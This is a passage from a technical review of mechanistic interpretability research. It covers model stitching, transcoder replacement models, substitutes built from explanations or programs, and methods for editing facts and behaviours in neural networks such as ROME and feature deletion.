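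Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained such adapters while keeping both halves fixed. They kept the adapter simple, so that it could translate between the networks but not do their work. For a transformer, it is a single linear map that acts on each token separately. If the first ℓ layers come from B and the rest from A, the cost of the exchange is the stitching penalty:

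$$\text{penalty} = \min_s L\big(A_{>\ell} \circ s \circ B_{\le \ell}\big) - L(A)$$

Here *s* is the adapter and *L* is the test error. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer for image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other without labels. In a control that stitched an untrained network to a trained one, the penalty was high, especially when the untrained network supplied many of the layers. The simple adapter was essential to this control, because retraining the whole upper half instead could leave the test unable to distinguish a trained lower half from a random one.

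Language models from the same family fit together less well. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models with linear adapters and measured the loss.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller first, then larger | Larger first, then smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
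| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues consider these losses close to the originals and take them as support for the idea that models trained on the same data share features. The losses are less encouraging for repair, because all six joined models predict text worse than either of the models their halves came from, although GPT-2 small followed by GPT-2 medium comes within 0.01 of the smaller model's loss.

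An adapter can also succeed for the wrong reason. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found that a late layer of one small image network could feed a much earlier layer of another with little loss of accuracy, even though the earlier layer would be expected to need much less processed input. They suspect that the adapter had found other activations that happened to produce the right answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) examines a related failure, where the joined network relies on a clue, such as a pattern of pixels, that neither network had learned to use. One precaution is to train the adapter to reproduce the receiving network's normal activations instead of the right final answers. Chen and colleagues did this, and *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares the two approaches.

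Stitching tests the interface between two halves of a network. If a linear adapter works well, that is evidence that both halves store the needed information in similar ways. But the borrowed half has its own faults, and stitching doesn't require a description of anything in it.

### Training an imitation

A transcoder can run in place of the feedforward layer it imitates. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced every feedforward layer of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, kept the attention layers, and called the result a replacement model. A version with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts.

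These prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match of 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on prompts from its own study. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, transcoders and prompts all differ.

The replacement model agrees with the original only half the time, which makes it a poor guide to the original, so Ameisen and colleagues also build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. They then run the prompt through both models and correct each layer by adding the difference between the real output and the transcoder's.

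Suppose a layer outputs 5.0 and the transcoder outputs 4.2. Adding an error term of 0.8 corrects the output to exactly 5.0. This match is guaranteed however bad the transcoder is, so it isn't evidence that the local replacement model works in the same way as the original. Now suppose a researcher changes an earlier feature, and the real layer then outputs 3.0 and the transcoder 3.1. The error term stays at 0.8, so the local replacement model gives 3.9 instead of 3.0. To find out whether the two models work in the same way, we have to compare how they respond to changes.

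Ameisen and colleagues made this comparison. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew over later layers, and the size of the effects could be badly wrong. However, the influence their graphs assigned to one feature over another predicted fairly well what happened in the original model when they removed the first feature, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

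The error terms also limit what researchers can explain. With cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt. The rest started at error terms, which have no inputs and no known meaning. With standard transcoders, they could trace only 37%. In one case, the model refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Almost everything active on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal.

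The explanation does not cover attention at all. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The method traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

The shortcuts that make cross-layer transcoders easy to read can be misleading. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", standard transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another over several layers, while the cross-layer version reduces this chain to a single step. If the original model does use the whole chain, the replacement computes the same answer in a different way.

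Replacing every feedforward layer can preserve a model's broad behaviour but lose detail. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes an experiment in which transcoders replaced 32 feedforward layers in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator, without any error terms. In a side-by-side comparison of images for ten prompts, the modified model kept the original composition, object placement and style. Its errors were mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

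### Copying the output or preserving the behaviour

A substitute can copy a layer's output closely and still be the worse replacement, because later layers use only some parts of that output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with a much cruder substitute that kept only the layer's most active neurons, about 50 for each token, and set the rest to zero. By itself this worked worse than a transcoder, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a single linear map to adjust the result, the crude substitute preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoder did, even though it was still much worse at reproducing the layer's output. Part of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to make no difference to the model's behaviour.

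They also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers of the models studied, these neuron-like features account for about half of all feature activity. They reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different starting point, and they respond to small changes in the input much as the real layer does. The other features do neither reliably. If a feature matches a neuron, someone repairing the model can change that neuron's weights, but a feature that appears in only one training run may exist only in the transcoder.

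A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones are more mixed. Neurons also miss very specific patterns, such as particular two-word phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to such phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, and the best neuron almost never did.

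Training can produce a substitute that works well but doesn't explain the part it replaces. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) reports replacing all the attention layers of DeiT-Tiny, a small image classifier, with recurrent layers, which process parts of the image in sequence. After 200 passes through the training data for the new layers and another 100 for the whole network, the classifier was as accurate as before or slightly more so. This didn't require knowing what the attention heads had been doing. The final stage also adjusted the rest of the network, much as a mechanic might rebuild an engine around a new pump, so the new layers didn't have to fit the old interface.

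### Bridges to a readable model

A trained imitation would be more useful if people could read it. Gao and colleagues tried to make a readable one by training a weight-sparse model alongside an ordinary dense model. They connected the two with the same bridges that carried their quotation-mark edit from one model to the other. Every attention and feedforward layer has a bridge before it. The bridge's encoder applies a linear map to the dense model's activations and keeps only the largest values, which converts them into the sparse model's activations. Its decoder converts them back with another linear map.

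Part of the training resembles model stitching, in that a calculation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. Stitching leaves both networks unchanged, but this training adjusts the sparse model until the result matches the dense model's predictions.

Gao and colleagues hope that the sparse model can then serve as a readable replacement for the dense one, but their results are preliminary and come from four-layer models. Their edits for quotation marks and colons are evidence that directions in the dense model carry the same information as the edited sparse channels, but weaker evidence about the circuits, because the two models could compute that information differently. Since sparse models take so much compute to train, Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridged model for a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception, instead of for everything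 a large model can do.

### Curve detectors built by hand

An early success in building a substitute without training involved the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how it builds these detectors, then used the main ideas to set the weights of an artificial network by hand. On synthetic images of curves in a range of sizes and orientations, the artificial neurons responded approximately as the natural ones did.

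The matching responses to synthetic curves are strong evidence that the researchers had understood how the network detects a curve, because the artificial neurons were not trained and so could not have learned the answer. However, the explanation was written for synthetic curves. Photographs also contain fur, shadows and text, and a natural curve detector may respond weakly to some of these in ways that later layers use. The match on synthetic curves doesn't show whether the artificial neurons reproduce those weak responses.

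### A layer run from written explanations

Few components in a language model are as easy to describe as a curve detector. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested whether one-sentence explanations were good enough to run a layer of Pythia 160M:

1. They trained a transcoder on the model's sixth feedforward layer. It has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at a time.
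2. A language model read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a sentence explaining it. It did this for every feature.
3. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, read each explanation together with a new passage. It rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
4. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings, kept the 32 highest and fed them into the second half of the transcoder, which produced the layer's output.

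Testing the substitute on 10,000 passages took about 327 million ratings. The transcoder alone, with its true activations, raised the loss to that of a Pythia model only 25% of the way through its training. With activations predicted from the explanations, the loss was like that of a model 10% to 15% of the way through, which was about as bad as setting the layer's output to zero.

They also tried replacing only some of the features. Replacing a random subset, rather than the features with the best explanations, gave a worse result than zeroing. A similar experiment with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream gave no better results.

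The main problem is false alarms. An explanation's specificity is the share of inactive cases that it correctly identifies as inactive. On any token, 32,736 of the 32,768 features are inactive, so even 99% specificity produces about 327 false alarms alongside 32 true activations. The table shows how many false alarms to expect at different levels of specificity, and how many of the features marked as active really are, assuming that the explanations catch all 32.

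| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of marked features that are really active |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

Paulo and Belrose measured a specificity of about 80%. The rescaling in the last step was meant to compensate for this by making each feature's predicted activations follow the same distribution as its real ones. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand therefore keeps only about the top thousandth of its ratings. This removes most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions. Without the rescaling, the model predicted text about as badly as one that had barely been trained.

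The rescaling also takes information from the original part, since the explanation doesn't include how often a feature should be active. Matching the ratings to the empirical distribution of activations did make the rewritten layer perform better than a zeroed one, but then even more of its performance comes from the measurements rather than from the explanation.

The task was also fairly easy, since the explanations were needed only to predict when a feature is active and how strongly. The directions that each feature writes into the residual stream still came from the trained transcoder. Someone repairing the network with only the 32,768 sentences would also have had to work out those directions.

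One likely reason for the false alarms is that the explaining model was given only passages in which the feature was active. Suppose a feature responds to men's names, but only after a title such as "Mr". From the active cases alone, the model might describe the feature as "men's names". That description fits every example but would cause false alarms on most men's names, which appear without a title. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing the explaining model pairs of very similar features, so that it must describe how they differ.

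### Attention patterns as Python programs

A program leaves less room for interpretation than a sentence. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write Python programs that imitate attention heads. For each head, the language model received a summary of where the head attends in a set of simple stories, then wrote a function that takes a sentence and returns a table of attention weights. The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

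They scored each program by how far its attention weights overlap with the head's:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Here *A* contains the head's attention weights and *Â* contains the program's. If the head's weights on three words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program's are 1, 0 and 0, the overlap is 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43.

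For 96% of the heads in GPT-2 small and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the best program was one written for a different head. In TinyLlama, choosing from the whole collection of programs raised the average overlap from 0.28 to 0.67. So most of these explanations came from searching a large collection rather than from studying the head they explain, as if a mechanic had tried every pump on the shelf to find one that fit. This method is legitimate, but it makes tests on new text more important.

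Hayes and colleagues then ran the programs inside the models in place of the heads, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. They measured the change in perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16%, a rise in loss of about 0.15. They compared this with two controls. One deleted the heads, and the other gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that looks at the first token. With the wrong programs, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

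| Model | Programs compared with deleting the same heads |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Less damage at every level tested |
| Llama 3B | Less damage at every level tested |
| TinyLlama | No difference for roughly the first quarter of the heads, then less damage |

Deletion is a more informative control than a wrong program. A wrong program makes a head copy information from the wrong places, which is worse than copying nothing, so the program being tested can beat it easily. Some of the wrong programs may also not have been very wrong, since Hayes and colleagues report that their categories failed a check of whether they were clearly distinct. In TinyLlama, many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, so deleting them works as well as replacing them with a good program.

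The same problem affects the results on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing 30% to 40% of the heads with programs did little harm, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting heads worked about as well as replacing them until half were gone in GPT-2 small and a third in TinyLlama. If the model can answer the questions without a head, its answers can't show that a program does that head's job.

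The programs also replace only a head's queries and keys, leaving its learned values and output matrix in place. They compute attention from the text instead of the residual stream, which the original head uses. Repairing an earlier layer could therefore change the original head's attention, but not the program's.

### Representations from an equation

Researchers can also replace what a network stores rather than the part that computes it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether networks store a structured input, such as a list or a sentence, as a sum of terms that each link an item to its position.

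Two letters are enough to see how this works. Let A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, let the first position have the vector (1, 0) and let the second have (0, 1). Multiplying each letter by its position and adding the results gives (3, 1) for "CA" and (1, 3) for "AC". If we added the letters without their positions, both would give 4. The general formula is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

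where $f_i$ is a vector for an item, $r_i$ is a vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. *W* and *b* convert the result into the network's own coordinates.

McCoy and colleagues choose what counts as a position, such as "third from the left" or "subject of the sentence". Training then finds the numbers that bring *E* as close as possible to the network's vectors. The substitute's form therefore comes from an explanation, but its numbers are fitted to the original. Training does not use the network's final answers, so they can still be used to test the substitute.

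The first test used ten small networks that reverse a list of letters. One half of each network encodes the list as a single vector, and the other half produces the reversed list from that vector. The equation replaced the whole first half. When it defined each letter's position by counting from both ends of the list, the networks still got at least 99.98% of the lists completely right. Equations that treated position differently served as wrong parts for comparison. One that ignored position did poorly, as it should. One that identified each letter's position by its neighbours also did worse than the successful version, even though it had 729 possible positions to fit instead of 21, so the success didn't come from having more numbers to adjust.

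The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic puzzles, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical change. The equation replaced the vectors for the input at every layer, except for wording that was the same in every example. With the best choice of positions, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

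Because the equation is a sum, McCoy and colleagues could also change one term at a time. When the model was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the term for 3 and added the corresponding term for 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked about 98% of the time, and the average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90%.

They also tested the equation on combinations of letter and position that were left out of the fitting. For instance, they fitted it without any list that had C in third place, then used it on lists that did. If the equation only stored a separate vector for each letter in each place, it could place the unfamiliar letters only by chance. Three unfamiliar letters have six possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. In nearly all the letter networks, the equation did much better than that when several combinations were new,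 so the networks probably combine items and positions systematically.

The equation describes the vectors in which a network stores its input, but not how the network builds them, and the model's own weights still turn them into an answer. A successful substitution also doesn't show that the network uses exactly the chosen positions, because a more detailed scheme can always imitate a simpler one. For example, a scheme that counts positions from both ends would work even for a network that counts only from the left.

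In one experiment, the substitute worked better than the original. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's vector for the full stop at its end. For complex sentences, the decoder made fewer mistakes, often far fewer, when given the equation's vector instead of the model's own. The researchers think the model follows the equation imperfectly and that the substitute removes the noise. That is plausible, but removing the noise could make the model worse if other parts have adapted to it, as with neuron P, whose extra tenth another neuron subtracts.

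### What a substitute has to beat

If a network still works with a new part in place, it may be because the part is good or because the network never needed it. Deletion separates the two, and we can put the result on a scale:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

If the loss is 3.00 with the original part, 3.20 with nothing in its place and 3.05 with the substitute, the substitute has restored 0.15 of the 0.20 that the part contributed, or 75%. For Paulo and Belrose's layer, the share is close to zero. For the TinyLlama heads whose removal does the least damage, both the amount restored and the amount contributed are close to zero, so the test can't show whether a substitute works. It makes more sense to test explanations on parts whose removal raises the loss substantially.

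A substitute should also outperform a wrong part built the same way. Otherwise, it may be succeeding for a reason unrelated to the explanation, such as producing outputs of about the right size. The wrong part must be able to succeed for such reasons too, so the lists with 729 positions make a better control than a program that sends a head's attention to the wrong words.

The hardest test is on inputs unlike those used to build the substitute. The wire that replaced P worked on every positive number and failed on every negative one. A component deep in a network can receive unfamiliar inputs from its neighbours as well as from new text, as with the transcoders that did well only under their training conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues also test replaced layers one at a time, because a substitute that does exactly what the original did should score about the same whether or not other layers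 are replaced too.

None of the experiments on language models used a part written entirely from an explanation. Paulo and Belrose kept the trained directions, Hayes and colleagues kept the values and output matrices, and McCoy and colleagues fitted their numbers to the original. Replacing trained curve detectors with hand-built ones comes closest to what the mechanic does, but curve detectors are among the simplest parts anyone has found.

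## Correcting a fault at its source

A good substitute leaves a network behaving as it did before. A repair has to change one behaviour and leave the others alone, so there is more to check:

1. Find the component responsible for the fault.
2. Predict what a particular change to it will do.
3. Make the change.
4. Test the faulty behaviour, including on reworded prompts.
5. Test related behaviour that should change as well.
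6. Test abilities that should stay the same.

A developer who skips the second step and adjusts the component until the fault goes away may still repair it, but a repair made this way is weaker evidence of understanding.

### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues used their weight pieces to make a small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". This was a demonstration, since the original completions were not faulty. The change is difficult to make because colons and equals signs mostly appear in ordinary text, where the model's behavior should stay the same.

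In the third of the model's four feedforward layers, they found six pieces that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly active elsewhere, even on the same character in other contexts. They edited one of the six. They kept its read direction, *V*, so that it still responds to the same thing, and replaced its write direction, *U*, with one that raises the logit of "o":

$$W' = W - (U + \alpha\,\hat{u}_o)\,V^\top$$

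Here $\hat{u}_o$ is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The formula has a minus sign because this piece's reading is negative at the start of an emoticon. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the piece adds −2*U* to the residual stream before the edit and 6$\hat{u}_o$ after it.

The edit made "o" more likely, as they had predicted. To measure side effects, they calculated the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, both on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on all text where the piece plays no role. They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of retraining that learns a small correction to a weight matrix from examples. They applied LoRA to the same matrix and penalised side effects as well as wrong completions during training. With 10 examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the hand edit near emoticons but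 not on other text. With 947 examples, it did better on both.

The comparison slightly favors LoRA, because the team chose LoRA's training examples by looking for places where the edited piece mattered, so the retraining relied on the same knowledge of the piece as the hand edit. However, Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to handle nothing else, and they call the example cherry-picked. They also measured success only where the edited piece is active, so the result doesn't show what happened to emoticons that the other five pieces handle.

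### Rewriting a fact with ROME

Most editing experiments change facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves facts. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" to obscure the subject, then restored one activation at a time.

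Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Feedforward layers in the middle of the model accounted for much of this recovery.

Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers work as a lookup table. The neurons' activations on a subject form a key, *k*, and the layer's second matrix turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which carries what the model knows about the subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), rewrites one entry. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works like this:

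1. Average the neurons' activations on the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 different contexts. This is the key, $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" but changes its predictions after "Space Needle is a" as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ gives $v_*$ and other keys give nearly the same values as before:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

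*C* describes how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia. If the keys point in all directions equally often, *C* cancels out, which simplifies a small example. Suppose the value is a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris, and the matrix is (1, 1). Changing the Space Needle's value from 1 to −1 turns the matrix into (−1, 1).

| Seattle landmark | Key | Value before | Value after |
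|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| One with a similar key | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | −0.2 |
| One with an unrelated key | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The edit also moved the second landmark to Paris, which nobody intended. Using the real *C* reduces this kind of damage but can't always prevent it.

On a standard test of 10,000 facts, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, and ordinary retraining of a single layer did so 99.6% of the time. In a harder test with false statements, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to reworded prompts without spreading to other subjects, while each rival method failed at one or the other.

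### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of a ROME edit, which they scored as

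$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where *p* is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits to layers 4 to 9 could still change them.

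One reason for caution is that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and other editing methods, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of changing it. Across these combinations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a model builds up a fact over many layers, and that a strong edit to one layer can override the others.

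*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* offers a more specific explanation, which a layer with two neurons can illustrate. The first neuron is 1 on prompts whose answer is Paris and −1 on those whose answer is Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second neuron is always 0, though later layers would treat a negative value as "Rome". This layer therefore plays no part in the answer. Yet patching a Rome prompt's value along the direction (1, 1) into a Paris prompt changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model answers "Rome". Patching both neurons gives (−1, 0), and the answer remains "Paris".

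*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports a direction like this in a feedforward layer of GPT-2 small. The task was to complete a sentence with the right name. Patching along the direction removed 47% of the logit difference, while patching the layer's whole activation slightly increased it. Patching along similar directions changed facts in GPT-2 XL, and ROME edits were roughly equivalent to interventions along one direction. A ROME edit can therefore work by activating a path that the model doesn't normally use.

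Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In examples from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it pointed to layer 16, 12 or 20 for the Eiffel Tower's location. Results for whole layers are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers identified by tracing were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, although several methods of locating facts agreed with one another. These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, who asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to edit that fact.

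### Facts that should change together

If someone edits a model so that it names a different sibling for the musician Prince, other answers should change too. The RippleEdits benchmark tests this with several kinds of question, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses Prince to illustrate them. The table combines questions of these kinds with results from *SUIT* (2025) for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads a change over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged, and SUIT is a newer method of the same general type.

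| Question after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? (his full name) | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? (Prince) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who is the new sibling's sibling? (a logical consequence) | 19% | 21% | 26% |
| Who is Prince's mother? (should not change) | 22% | 60% | 50% |

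The newer methods score perfectly when a question uses another name for Prince but fail when it only describes him, possibly because the edit responds to a key the model computes from his name. However, an exact zero for three methods is suspicious and could also mean that the sample contained very few questions of this kind. The perfect scores also call for some caution, because *PropMEND* (2025) warns that models can answer some of these questions by copying from the edited fact.

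Researchers have tried to make edits spread further by editing the related facts as well. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules for this and describes logical consequences as the hardest category. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) tests a method on questions that take two to four steps of reasoning. The method's average score was 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than the best rival's, and 15.8% higher on four-step questions. But all the methods in this test received the other changed facts in each chain of reasoning. Supplying those facts is useful for updating a model, but a repair at the source shouldn't need a list of its consequences.

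### Deleting an unwanted cue

Locating the fault did help in an experiment that Marks, Rager and colleagues reported in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier, built on a small language model, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and nothing in the data could show that this was the wrong cue.

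The researchers used sparse autoencoders and attribution to find the features that most influenced the classifier. A person then looked at what each feature responded to and marked those that were irrelevant to the classifier's task. The researchers deleted the marked features and tested the edited classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

| Classifier | Right about profession | Output matches gender (ideally 50%) | Right about profession in the worst group |
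|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Unwanted features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one the classifier gets wrong most often out of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Deleting neurons instead of features raised accuracy on profession only to 75.5%, so features were the better components to delete here, though they had no advantage over neurons in the later MIB benchmark.

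The evidence for the explanation is better here than in most fact editing, because people chose the features by what they seemed to represent, without tuning the deletion to produce the right answers, and the classifier then changed as expected. The last row shows that ordinary training does just as well if balanced data is available. Deleting features is most useful when there is no balanced data but someone can recognise the unwanted cue, which is easy to do with gender.

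### Retraining and prompting

A comparison with retraining is hard to interpret for facts because nobody knows where the model stores them. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the facts would be stored. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and allowed training on each group's details to change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

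They then applied three methods of unlearning, which is training or editing a model to remove particular knowledge. They scored each method by the chance that its changes would distinguish a weight holding the target information from one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For removing email addresses from the smaller model, the best existing method was SimNPO, which retrains the model without first locating the information. It scored 0.515. Judged by the model's answers, SimNPO had worked well, though it slightly reduced the model's general ability.

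For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues let a simple retraining method change only the correct weights, so its score of 0.915 was expected. More importantly, it forgot the addresses slightly more thoroughly than SimNPO and did less harm to general ability. They then retrained each model on other people's details and asked it for the forgotten addresses up to 200 times. The method limited to the correct weights leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well with phone numbers and driver's licences.

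This may reconcile the result with those of Hase and colleagues, who judged edits by the model's immediate output. An edit in the wrong place can override a fact but leave it in the weights, where later training may restore it. Boglioni and colleagues caution that ordinary models may not store facts in such limited sets of weights. They suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards.

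Side effects also depend on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning methods the same. With every method, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the target while losing less of everything else. A model that is easier to take apart may therefore also be easier to repair, even by retraining.

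Prompting takes less effort than either approach. A developer can put an instruction or a corrected fact at the start of every prompt. This can't damage the weights, but it leaves the fault in them. Prompts may also suit the indirect questions that weight edits handle badly, and *ChainEdit* mentions a method that uses step-by-step reasoning to work out the consequences of a new fact. The emoticon, biography and unlearning experiments didn't include a prompt as a baseline, so they don't show whether changing the weights was worth the extra effort.

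### Faults with no single location

Truthfulness seems to have no single location, at least in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers identified the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* and found that editing the chosen heads worked clearly better than editing random ones.

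The researchers then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, 16 random heads were often as effective as the chosen 16, and both were about as good as retraining the attention output weights in every layer. The researchers also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of them were enough on their own, though none of the five was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Someone who had tested only one of these five might have concluded that it was the model's truthfulness head.

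Other behaviours have a main path and many smaller contributions. After "The princess lost", the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six weight pieces running alone raise this to 0.895. But when a search partly removed the other pieces in the most damaging way it could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A list of 150 pieces held up better, but the search still lowered the probability to 0.443.

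Removing one piece, which carries the information that a princess is female, makes "his" the most likely next word. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the model predicts "his" unless something contradicts it. A developer trying to correct that default would have trouble finding a faulty part, because the fault appears when a signal is missing. A fault can also lie in the method a network uses, as with the circuit that averages brackets instead of counting them, even though every part of that circuit may be working correctly.

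### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit proves that a change at that location can control the behaviour, but not that the network normally uses the location for that purpose or that no other location would work as well. Hase and colleagues add that it doesn't show whether the location is the best one to edit. To support a claim about location, researchers also need to try other places, using the best edit they can find for each. In Wang and Veitch's first experiment, the chosen heads may have done better than others only because the same activations determined both which heads to edit and what to add to them.

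An edit is better evidence for an explanation of what a component does when more of the edit came from that explanation. ROME finds its new value by searching for one that produces the desired answer, so getting that answer is weak evidence for the lookup-table account. Its success on reworded prompts is somewhat better evidence, because the search didn't use them. In the emoticon edit, the researchers took the new direction from the model's weights for "o" and left what the piece reads unchanged. The result would have been different if they had been wrong about when the piece is active, so the edit is good evidence for that part of their description, even though LoRA worked better.

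## How much of a network must be understood

A mechanic can replace a water pump without understanding the gearbox. Marks and colleagues likewise corrected their biography classifier without explaining most of the model. Researchers disagree about whether such partial knowledge is enough. The answer depends largely on the purpose, because correcting a known fault requires less understanding than showing that no serious fault remains.

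### The ambitious aim

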